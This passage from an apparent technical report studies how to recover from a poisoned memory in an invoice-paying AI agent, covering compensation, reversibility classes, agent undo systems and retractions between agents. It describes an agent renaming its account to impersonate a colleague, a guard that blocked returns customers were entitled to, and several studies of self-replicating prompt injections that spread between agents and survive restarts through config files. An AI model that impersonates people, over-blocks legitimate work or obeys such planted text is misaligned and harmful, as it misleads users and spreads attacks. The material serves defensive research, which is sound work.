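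Chu tested agents that used two small open models to make medication lists from the records of intensive-care patients. After someone withdrew or replaced a document, repairing only the affected memories used a fifth to a tenth as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as rebuilding all of them. Overall, however, the agents with selective repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens on these short records as an agent that kept no memory and reread the current documents before each answer. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, keeping a memory took fewer total tokens than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the agents had failed to extract some of the facts. Rereading only the documents allowed for the task used the fewest tokens at every length.

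Using memory was not clearly more accurate than rereading. No agent listed a withdrawn drug in 288 uses. When a document changed the strength of a drug, rereading picked up the new value for all 13 patients in one set of tests, while rebuilding and selective repair did so for eight or nine. However, none of the four main tests in the follow-up run showed a statistically significant difference. The study did not include an attacker, and real agents keep memories for many purposes other than saving tokens.

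For a supplier's bank details, though, Chu's comparison suggests a simpler design. The invoice agent pays X about once a month, so it gains little by remembering the account number. Before each payment, it could look the number up in a list that only a person can change, once that person has confirmed the details with the supplier. Rereading the invoice folder would be no safer than relying on memory, because the folder still contains the PDF.

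## Which effects outside the agent can be reversed?

After the invoice agent's memory is repaired, there is still $4,800 in account B, a receipt in someone's inbox and a wrong account number in the vendor register. The company needs to compensate for these external effects by taking further actions that counteract them. Database researchers worked out in the 1980s how to organise such actions for tasks that take too long to run as a single transaction.

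### Sagas

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car for one trip. If the trip were a single transaction, the airline would have to lock the seat and make other customers wait until the car booking finished. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of steps, called a saga, in which each step commits immediately and is paired with a compensating transaction. If the car booking fails, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

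Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, use an online bookshop to show why the order of undoing steps matters. The shop takes the books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, and then tries to book a courier. If no courier is available, it refunds the customer and unpacks the parcel, and only then adds the books back to the stock list. If the unpacking fails, the books are still in a parcel and the shop shouldn't list them as available.

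In the usual scheme, the software stores each counteraction when its step finishes and discards them all once the whole task succeeds. This suits a trip booking that visibly fails, but the payment to account B succeeded on day 9, so a saga would have discarded its counteraction long before day 12. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, also cover transactions like this one, which they call "committed erroneously". The system had no reason to reject the transaction, and the reason to undo it emerged only later.

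### Why the result is not the original state

If a bank returns a transfer, the account statement shows two transfers, and the bank may keep a fee. Other people may also have acted on the first transfer before it was returned, and the return doesn't undo what they did.

Korth and colleagues define this precisely. Let *T* be the transaction to undo, *CT* its compensating transaction, and dep(*T*) the transactions that read what *T* wrote. Let *X* be the actual history of all of them, starting from state *S*, and let *Y* be a history of dep(*T*) alone, starting from the same state. The compensation is *sound* if some such *Y* gives

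*X*(*S*) = *Y*(*S*)

In other words, the final state is one that the other transactions could have reached if *T* had never happened.

Their airline example fails this test. A plane has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the airline has already turned down ten requests.

| Event | Reserved seats | Rejected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| Customer 1 reserves five seats | 100 | 10 |
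| Customer 2 asks for three and gets none | 100 | 11 |
| Customer 1 cancels | 95 | 11 |
| If customer 1 had never booked | 98 | 10 |

After the cancellation, the records are valid and nobody holds a seat they shouldn't. But customer 2 would have been on the plane if customer 1 had never booked. Korth and colleagues accept this result as reasonable, although it isn't sound.

Soundness is easy to achieve when the other transactions only perform fixed steps whose order doesn't matter. If *T* adds $2 to a balance, someone else adds $5, and *CT* subtracts $2, the result is the same as if *T* had never run. Soundness is harder to achieve when someone makes a decision based on the interim state, as the airline did when it rejected customer 2. If the invoice company gets its $4,800 back, its balance will be right, but the company may have postponed another bill on day 10 because the balance looked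 low.

A counteraction can also involve choices that a program can't make without a policy. When a customer returns goods, the shop has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, cancel the replacement stock it ordered, and keep the customer on its mailing list. Korth and colleagues leave out actions that nothing can counteract, such as firing a missile.

### Five classes of action

Before an agent acts, its operator would like to know whether the action can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for this purpose, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

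| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
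| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

R1 has three conditions. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. The agent must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone's help. And no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of old values meets only the first condition.

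Under the scheme, each tool should have a record that gives its class and the reasons for it. The record can also name the counteraction, a time limit for using it, and whether the tool discloses information. If an R1 rating depends on a saved copy, the operator must specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the software can't confirm the copy before the action, the rating returns to the more cautious class. A tool without a record normally counts as R4.

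The MCP standard lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. These labels don't indicate what would reverse the action, who may reverse it, what that would cost or how long it would remain possible. Of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, 118 got a different class from the MCP labels than from their own records. For 61 of these, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask for approval.

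Sending content to outsiders on purpose is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because the recipient may have read it. If a notification is only a side effect of another change, its class depends on that change. Waghmare and Sufi admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

The definitions are more useful than the ratings published so far. The registry covers 536 tools, of which 203 change something, and 115 of those 203 are rated irreversible. But the ratings are drafts written with AI help. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and the reviewed ratings matched the registry's for 75 of 148 tools. They matched for only one of the 31 tools listed in the registry as restorable.

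### The invoice agent's effects

Applied to the invoice case, the definitions give roughly the following classes.

| Effect | Possible counteraction | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor register lists account B | Write account A back | R1 for the purchasing agent, if the old entry survives and no outsider has used the new one. R3 for the invoice agent, which can't edit the register. |
| $4,800 paid to account B | Ask the bank to recall the money | R3 while the bank might still recover it, R4 once the money is gone |
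| The emailed receipt | Send a correction | R4 |
| Company data in the receipt, such as its account number | Change whatever the data give access to | R4 |

The register entry shows how a class can change after the action. Before the purchasing agent paid $2,100 on day 10, correcting the entry would have been enough. Correcting it is still possible after that, but the payment requires a separate remedy.

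The class of a payment also depends on who receives it. If the agent had overpaid an honest supplier that deducts overpayments from the next bill, the payment would be R2. The agent would use the same payment tool in both cases, and no one could tell from the tool's description that account B belongs to a thief.

Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, even though the recipient still knows it. The company may have no similar way to make other leaked data useless, such as a price it had agreed with X in confidence.

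### Agent systems that undo their own work

A programmer who writes a saga knows its steps in advance and can write a counteraction for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a person or program has to find the counteractions another way. Recent systems differ in how they do this.

| System | Where the counteraction comes from | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model generates it with the plan | After a failure |
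| STRATUS | An undo agent works back through a record of executed actions | When a transaction fails a test of severity |
| Robust Agent Compensation | The developer, the tool's maker or a language model supplies it | After retries and alternatives fail |
| POLAR | Software derives it from rules that a person wrote | Before the action, to decide whether to allow it |

In SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model turns a request into a plan, a person approves it, and a model converts it into a program with a counteraction for every step. If a step fails, the program runs the counteractions in reverse order. The model also has to identify the information each counteraction needs, such as the booking reference for a cancellation, and it can get this wrong.

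STRATUS repairs faults in cloud computing systems. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how it groups repairs into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. It then decides whether to keep the repair based on a single number for the fault's severity. This rule is called Transactional Non-Regression. If restarting a server made the fault worse, the undo agent would reverse the restart. The rule needs a reliable measure of harm soon after the action. A cloud service has error rates and response times for this, but the payment to account B would have looked like a success by any measure the company had on day 9.

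Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take recovery out of the model's hands as far as possible. Their software, RAC, intercepts every tool call and writes it to a lasting log. When a call fails, RAC takes these steps:

1. It tries again if the failure looks temporary.
2. It asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
3. If both fail, it goes through the log in reverse order and runs a counteraction for each completed call.
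4. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context, so that the agent can plan its next step.

RAC looks for each counteraction first in the developer's settings and then in the tool's MCP description, where the maker can state, for example, that `cancel_flight` reverses `book_flight`. If it finds neither, it asks a language model. Most of the tests relied on the model.

On fairly easy customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97–100% of the time. Handing a customer over to a human counted as success, so these results are weak evidence about compensation. Perera and colleagues therefore added three problems with failures that weren't mentioned in the instructions. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

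| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the flight problem, the agent had to cancel two successful bookings after the third failed. Even with GPT-5.4, a newer model, none of the four methods solved this problem in any of three runs. This result gives little support for leaving counteractions to the model's judgment.

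SagaLLM had trouble with unexpected events because each one could trigger a new plan. In one extra test without the usual limits on tokens and planning rounds, it made ten new plans, used five million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary counteractions. But Perera and colleagues tested their own modified version, because the published code didn't run and its authors didn't reply. They also ran each problem only three times, so the exact scores mean little.

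POLAR is a gate that looks for a way back before the agent acts. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions, and what the reversal would lose. Before the agent makes a change, the software reads the current state and tries to assemble a sequence of counteractions, π. Each step *u* gets a score φ(*u*):

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the rule, between 0 and 1.
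- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation that loses something scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the size of the loss.
- An irreversible step or an outside side effect scores 0.

The whole sequence scores as much as its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over every step *u* in π

Under the strict policy used in the main tests, POLAR blocks any change that scores below 0.80 or lacks a complete sequence of counteractions that would undo it. For example, a cancellation with *w* = 0.95 and *l* = 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes. The sequence is only a candidate, since POLAR doesn't simulate the full result of the action or test whether the counteractions would work.

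Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and task type. On airline tasks, the average score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four weaker models, but fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for two stronger ones. Scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. The retail score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21, probably because POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to.

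Even the airline gains may not come from checking whether a change can be reversed. One variant removed all the rules that could approve a change on the airline tasks, so POLAR refused nearly everything. With Qwen3 8B, this variant gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full set of rules. A weak agent may simply do better when something stops it from acting. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

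A bank transfer would probably count as an outside side effect under POLAR and score 0. The strict policy would therefore have stopped the payment to account B, but also every legitimate payment by the invoice agent.

### When a counteraction fails or does damage

In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the software calls a human operator if a counteraction fails. RAC reports the error to the user, but its published algorithm then stops, so any earlier steps it hadn't yet undone stay in place. An operator would do better to continue with the counteractions that don't depend on the failed one.

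A missing counteraction is harder to notice, because RAC assumes that an action had no side effects if it can't find a counteraction for it. Perera and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a program would otherwise stop whenever it printed a page, which can't be unprinted. But an emailed receipt has no counteraction either, so RAC would treat it as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which treats an unclassified tool as irreversible, is safer for an agent that handles money, though it causes more interruptions.

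Some methods of undoing an action can work as documented and still destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, added a later change from another person, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. They tested each situation with four versions of the file.

| Way of undoing the edit | Later change in another paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
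| Restore the saved file | Erased the later change, 4 of 4 | Erased the later change, 4 of 4 |
| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |
| Merge the versions | Removed only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |

In a similar case, the agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact original state, but also deleted that row. A test that compared only the starting and final states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

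The same danger exists in the vendor register. Suppose X really does change banks on day 11, and an employee enters the new account, C. If the company restores account A on day 12, it erases a correct entry and the next payment goes to a closed account. The safer instruction is to change the entry to A only if it is still B. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of conditional correction in a database. It restored the old value when someone had changed a different row, and did nothing when someone had changed the same row.

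The agent may also have lost the authority to cancel a payment or correct a record, because the company has suspended it and replaced its credentials. Restoring its access for the cleanup would be a mistake while anyone still doubts its memory. The company therefore needs a person, or a separate program with its own narrow permissions, to run the counteractions. Either one also needs the references from the agent's log, because a bank has to identify a payment before it can recall it.

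An effect that is easy to reverse can still stay in place because nobody notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a question of Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated company. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. An administrator could have changed the name back in seconds, but nobody did before the run ended. Across 95 failed runs from several agent systems, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again. A language model made these judgments, so the numbers are approximate.

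### Delaying an effect instead of reversing it

Delaying an irreversible action can give the company full control over it for as long as the delay lasts, because the company can cancel the action instead of having to reverse its effects. If the invoice agent had queued the payment on day 9, and the company had found the fraud while the payment was still in the queue, someone could have deleted it without the bank's help, and the thief would have received no money. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists deferring an action separately from rolling it back.

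Staging is similar but involves the other party. Colombo and Pace give the example of software that makes provisional bookings at several places and prepares both a confirmation and a cancellation for each. If every booking succeeds, it confirms them all, and otherwise it cancels them all. This is cleaner than cancelling firm bookings because each place knows from the start that the booking may be cancelled. It works only if the other party offers provisional bookings and keeps them open long enough.

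The main drawback is that other people have to wait. Korth and colleagues developed their theory because long tasks made such waiting unreasonable, especially for designers who needed to see each other's unfinished work. The output commit problem, described earlier, already forces a short delay for crash recovery, but waiting for someone to discover a fraud can take days or weeks.

For the invoice company, a hold of just over three days would have kept the $4,800 in its account until day 12. This would have helped only if the company still discovered the fraud on the same day. If it became suspicious because X complained about not being paid, the hold would only have postponed the complaint. A delay is much more useful if somebody uses it to check the payment, for example by phoning X about the new account.

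Whether a hold is worth its cost depends on how likely fraud is. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the company would catch half of the frauds during the hold, and each fraud costs $4,800. The hold then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $4,800 = $2.40 per payment, which a single late fee could exceed. If one in 50 payments to a newly changed account is fraudulent, the same hold saves an average of $48 per payment. On these invented figures, the company should hold the first payment to any new account and let routine payments through.

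Asking a person for approval is another form of delay, and it can quickly become a burden. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack and found 1,904 points where the agent would have had to ask. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. People who approve something several times an hour may stop reading the requests, so the agent should ask rarely enough that they still check details such as an account number.

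### When the only remedy is to tell someone

For some effects, the only remedy is to notify whoever received them. For example, if a developer tests an agent with live internet access and it submits a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, the developer can only tell the police that the tip was false.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, such a tip would be R4, because it delivers content to an outsider. Restoring the agent's test environment would not change the police's records. The developer could only tell the police that the tip was false, so they could disregard it and check whether anyone had acted on it.

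A notice like this becomes less useful as time passes. If sent on the first day, it could stop a detective from reading the tip. If the developer took two months to notice the mistake, the police might already have interviewed people or put a name in a file, and each of those would need its own correction.

The invoice company should treat its receipt in the same way. It can't unsend the email, but it can write to the recipient, identify the payment, say that the account details were fraudulent and ask whether anyone has used them. If the receipt went to the thief, a correction is useless and might reveal what the company knows, so the company should tell the bank first. For these notices, it needs a list of everyone the agent contacted after day 0, which it can get from the mail server.

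## What if other agents have already acted on the bad information?

On day 10 the invoice agent told the purchasing agent about account B, and the purchasing agent changed the vendor register and paid $2,100. Removing M1 from the invoice agent's memory doesn't undo the register change or the payment. It also doesn't remove the purchasing agent's own copy of the claim, which is outside the recovery boundary.

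The register can then undo the repair. Suppose the company deletes M1, rebuilds S1 and restarts the invoice agent without correcting the register. When X's next invoice arrives, the agent has no note of X's account, so it looks in the register, finds account B, pays it and saves a new note. The new note repeats M1, but its source is now the company's own official record, so deleting everything that came from suppliers' documents would not remove it.

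The register also looks like independent confirmation. The support test of Wang, Yu and colleagues, described earlier, accepts a plan if an unaffected tool result supports it. In a graph that covers only the invoice agent, a register lookup counts as unaffected, so a plan to pay account B could pass. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influence it. M1 influenced the register entry but did not support it, and only a record that covers both agents would show this.

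### Routes between agents

A false claim can reach another agent in several ways, and each leaves something behind when the company restores only the sender.

| Route | Example | What remains after the company restores the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Message | It tells the purchasing agent about account B | The purchasing agent's own note |
| Shared memory | It saves M1 in a store that several agents read | M1, if the store is outside the snapshot, and any copies other agents made |
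| Shared file | It writes account B into a supplier list | The file, and the memory of any agent that read it |
| Delegated task | It asks a helper to schedule next month's payments to X | The finished schedule |

Repetition makes the claim look better supported than it is. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents treat each other's output as a premise, store it without checking it, and reuse it. If four agents now list account B, the company still has only one source for it, the PDF.

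### Experiments on spread

In 2024 two research projects showed that a hostile prompt can spread by getting each agent that reads it to pass it on. Morris II (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi) spread between email assistants. The software automatically indexed incoming mail, and an assistant later retrieved the hostile message while writing its own email. Prompt Infection (Lee and Tiwari) passed directly from one model to another. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), a single compromised agent could infect others through ordinary messages, like an epidemic. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own red-teaming system had found self-copying prompts (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents copied the prompts into emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools.

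The agents in those attacks were connected to each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests assistants that belong to different people, have private memories and are linked only by the files their users exchange. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 assistants and one planted hostile file. An assistant that read the file could store the attacker's goal and later write it into a new file, which another user's assistant might read. The researchers ran every simulation twice with each of four models.

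| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs that reached a second assistant in a chain | Runs that reached a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

These figures depend on the attacker's web service. The hostile text told assistants to send each new file through the service, which put back a fresh copy of the full text. In a separate test without the service, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack fully infected 21% of assistants and reached a second assistant in 30% of runs. It usually died out because an infected assistant left the text out of the file it was writing.

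In larger simulations with 30 assistants, one file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. It infected 14 assistants directly, and 22 of the 30 infections in that run traced back to it. Some chains of infection paused for more than 20 steps and then resumed because the files were still in circulation. The paper concludes that resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, since the next infected file can reinfect that assistant. About half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of transmissions, so an operator should check the most widely read files first.

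M1 is simpler because it contains no instruction to copy itself. It reached the purchasing agent because a supplier's account number is useful to that agent. The experiments therefore don't show how far a plain false fact like M1 would spread.

A claim can also change as it passes between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents. After each pair exchanged messages, the software wiped their conversation, so an idea survived only if an agent had written it to a file. Some ideas kept spreading as their content changed. In one chain, a message about agents' dependence on American technology became one about their dependence on Linux machines. A search for the original wording would have missed the later versions.

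More capable models tended to be harder to persuade, with exceptions. In teams of six coding agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt an idea about AI supremacy, but Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave nearly complete protection. However, the warning was about ideas that include a call to spread them, and a message about a supplier's new bank account contains no such call to make an agent suspicious.

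Fixing only the source may not be enough. *INFA-Guard* (2026) compared defending a group of agents against only the original attackers with a defense that also covered the agents they had infected. Infected agents passed the harmful content on, and in one case the whole system failed even after the software had found and fixed the original attackers.

### Repair messages between independent services

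The closest worked-out precedent for repairing the receivers is older than language-model agents. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, built Aire for websites with different owners that call each other's services. Like Retro, it reruns affected work instead of discarding it, but it also carries the repair across the boundary between owners:

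1. During normal work, each service logs the requests and responses it exchanges. Every one has an identifier that both sides keep.
2. After an attack, an administrator identifies the bad request and cancels it.
3. The service rolls back the data that the request changed, then reruns the later requests that used those data.
4. If the rerun changes anything the service once sent to another service, Aire sends a repair message. It names the earlier request or response and asks the receiver to delete or replace it, or to add a request that should have been there.
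5. The receiver decides whether to allow the repair. If it does, it repairs its own data and sends repair messages to the services it had contacted in turn.

No single party coordinates the whole repair, because the owners may not all trust the same one. If a service is offline, repair messages for it stay in a queue, so the others don't have to wait.

Chandra and colleagues argue that this process eventually removes every effect of the attack. Their argument goes through the affected messages in order of arrival. The first is the attack itself, and cancelling it makes its receiver correct up to the next affected message. Whatever that receiver sends in the rerun is therefore correct too, and the same reasoning applies to each later message. The process is sure to end only if rerunning a step always gives the same result. Otherwise, a service might keep revising messages it had already corrected.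 Aire records random values and other unpredictable inputs to prevent this. A version for agents would also have to save each new answer from the language model and reuse it in later reruns.

The researchers tested Aire on four attacks they constructed themselves, because they knew of no real attack that had spread this way. In one, an administrator's mistake in a login service let an attacker join a question forum as somebody else and post a question containing code, which the forum automatically copied to a third site. When the administrator undid the mistake, Aire removed the false account, the question and the copied code, and kept the legitimate users' posts. With 100 legitimate users, the forum reran only 105 of its 2,196 requests, which took 84 seconds, about half as long as the original work.

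The forum had also sent a daily summary email that included the attacker's question. Aire couldn't unsend the email, so it sent the administrator the text the email should have contained. It also notified a user who had downloaded the attacker's code.

Partial repair also worked. When the third site was offline, the other two repaired themselves immediately, and the third followed once it came back. In another test, a spreadsheet service rejected the repair messages because the sender's credentials had expired. Aire kept the messages until the user logged in and renewed the credentials. In normal use, Aire added 19–30% to the forum's processor load and stored about 6–9 KB per request.

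Aire assumes that somebody has already identified the bad request, that the underlying software is sound, and that every affected service runs Aire and still has its logs. It can't make anyone forget leaked information. If a service doesn't run Aire, the sender's administrator receives a notice of the repair that Aire couldn't deliver. For the invoice company, this would usually happen with the bank and other companies' agents. The notice is still useful because it identifies a specific message for a person to correct.

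### Rolling back, retracting and quarantining

The company has three options for the purchasing agent and any other downstream agents. It can roll all the agents back to a consistent earlier point, send retractions that each receiver handles itself, or have each receiver quarantine whatever has arrived since the suspected date.

| Difficulty | Joint rollback | Retractions | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
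| Separate owners | Every owner must agree to lose recent work | Each owner can accept or refuse | Each owner can act alone |
| Missing message records | Still works if the agents coordinated their snapshots | Miss every receiver that the records omit | Still works if each item shows when it arrived, but covers more if the sender is unknown |
| Legitimate parallel work | Lost | Mostly kept | Hidden until someone checks it |

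Joint rollback discards the most work. If the two agents exchange messages every day, restoring the invoice agent to before day 0 means taking the purchasing agent back about as far, so the purchasing agent loses twelve days of orders and register updates because of one message. Another company is unlikely to accept this for a customer's fraud case. Joint rollback makes most sense for agents with one owner that have worked together for an hour or two, such as several helpers on one programming task.

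Quarantine is the fastest option because nobody has to find the false claim first. On day 12, the purchasing agent's operator could hide everything the agent had received from the invoice agent since day 0, then release the legitimate messages after checking them. But this would leave account B in the register, because the purchasing agent wrote that entry itself. The quarantine therefore also has to cover what the agent wrote after reading the message. If nobody recorded which entries came from which message, the operator has to quarantine everything the agent has written since day 10.

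A retraction is the most precise option, but the receiver has to act on it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents that agree too early are more likely to ignore later corrections, and the two agents at the invoice company had agreed on account B for two days. Software outside the model should therefore hide the affected entries, rather than leave the model to weigh the retraction against what it already believes. The agent should then reconsider any plan that used those entries.

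The company could combine the methods by quarantining first, which stops further payments within minutes, and then using retractions to sort the bad messages from the good ones. It should correct the register before it restarts either agent.

### Tracing a message through several agents

To send a retraction, the company has to know who received the claim and what they did with it. Each message therefore needs a provenance record with an identifier, the sender, the time, and the items the sender relied on. The receiver has to store the identifier with anything it derives from the message. The company could then follow the links from the PDF to M1, then to the message on day 10, the register entry, and the $2,100 payment.

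*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) builds a graph of this kind from the logs of several cooperating agents. Its nodes are the agents' actions, and its three types of arrow run from each action to the same agent's next one, from the sending of a message to its receipt, and from an action that produces data to an action that uses them. Starting from a visible error, the software follows the arrows backwards and ranks the earlier actions by how likely they are to be the cause.

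On 550 synthetic failures, its first choice was right in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% when GPT-4 read the whole log. But the test was fairly easy, because an action's position in the log was enough to find the cause in 87.3% of cases. Wang had planted 60% of the faults in the second or third step. Each failure also had only one cause, and the logs were accurate. The test included nothing like a false note that is first used nine days after it was written.

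AgentTrace uses its graph to find causes, but the company can also follow the arrows forwards from M1 to list everyone who needs the retraction. However, the graph covers only logged events. If the purchasing agent had told another company's agent about account B, the invoice company might see only that a message had been sent. The other company would have to continue the search in its own records, much as each service does in Aire.

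The logs also need protection from the agents they describe. If an agent has access to its own log, an attacker who can influence the agent might get it to remove the link between M1 and the message. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they reviewed.

### Who may tell an agent to forget?

A message that makes an agent forget something is also a way to alter its memory. Suppose the purchasing agent has a correct note saying never to pay account B. If it obeys any message claiming to be a retraction, the thief can ask it to disregard that note.

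Aire requires credentials for every repair, and each service applies its own rules about which repairs to accept. Chandra and colleagues rejected a design in which anyone who knew a request's identifier could ask for its repair, because an attacker who broke into one service would find many identifiers there and could rewrite past requests at other services. In the tests, a service accepted a repair only on behalf of the user who had made the original request. When a service has to correct one of its own past responses, it sends the receiver only a short token. The receiver then collects the correction from the service's known address, which lets it check the service's identity.

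Checking credentials alone wouldn't have stopped a false retraction from the invoice agent, which had valid credentials throughout the twelve days. A person or a separate program should send the retractions, as with the counteractions for payments.

The company can also limit the damage a false retraction could do. A retraction should apply only to the sender's own earlier messages, and it should hide the affected entries instead of deleting them, so that someone can restore them. It should name the old message by its identifier instead of quoting it. A quotation would again show the receiving agent the claim that X's account is B, and it could restart the spread if the old message contained a self-copying prompt. A retraction also shouldn't supply the replacement account number, because a thief would want to change that number. Account A should go through the same phone check as any other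 new bank details. If the entry to be hidden is a restriction, such as a payment limit or a fraud warning, a person should approve the change first.

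## Is an agent reset to its starting configuration known to be good?

The company can reset the invoice agent to its original instructions and an empty memory while knowing very little about the attack. It doesn't need a date, as it would for a rollback, or a record of which notes came from which, as it would for selective repair. It also doesn't need a detector that can tell M1 from a true note. The reset removes S1 even if nobody recorded its link to M1, along with any other false notes nobody has found yet.

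Measures milder than a full reset can leave the cause of a problem in place. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes an agent that relapses after a user corrects it in conversation, because the poisoned preference is still in storage and a later task retrieves it. Srivastava and He warn that behaviour learned from poisoned records continues until someone cleans or rebuilds the store. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a full reset as their standard of clean forgetting. In their tests, deleting only the memory record left a secret as likely to leak as before.

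Restarting the software does not restore an agent's original configuration if its files have changed. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, which loads certain files into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session. A single hostile message could make an agent write the attacker's text into one of those files. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the text survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. To reset the agent, the company therefore has to restore the original configuration from a copy that the agent could never change.

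A reset deletes every legitimate note. On the invented figures used earlier, lost notes cost $20 a day, so resetting an agent that has run for *D* days costs 20*D* dollars. With a median dwell time of 14 days, the best choice of snapshot had an expected cost of about $1,400, so a reset is cheaper if the agent is less than about 70 days old. If attacks usually stay hidden for longer, with a median of 122 days, a reset is cheaper up to about 230 days. This calculation assumes that the reset agent is clean and stays clean, and that the only harm from losing a note is the time it takes to type it in again.

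### The same document can work again

In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a field such as a website's search box, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have such a fix, because a language model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these measures only make an attack harder.

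The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its high privileges on the outsider's behalf. The article advises limiting what the agent can do when an attack succeeds, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

This argument rests on how the models work, and it doesn't rule out large improvements in practice. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues described earlier, some models stored false memories far less often than others. But even a low rate protects a reset agent only for a while. Suppose a hostile document has a 5% chance of planting its note when the agent reads it. If the agent reads twelve such documents in a year and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The risk is probably higher for the invoice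 agent, because the supplier's PDF has already worked once on the same model with the same instructions.

To test reinfection directly, researchers would clean a compromised agent, show it the same material again and count how often the attack succeeds a second time. Such evidence is scarce. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers and found little testing of what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair.

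The closest evidence comes from repeated attacks. In *AgentWorm*, when an infected agent failed to infect another, it tried again with a different approach, and an agent that had resisted one message could comply with a later one. These retries noticeably raised the success rate for several models.

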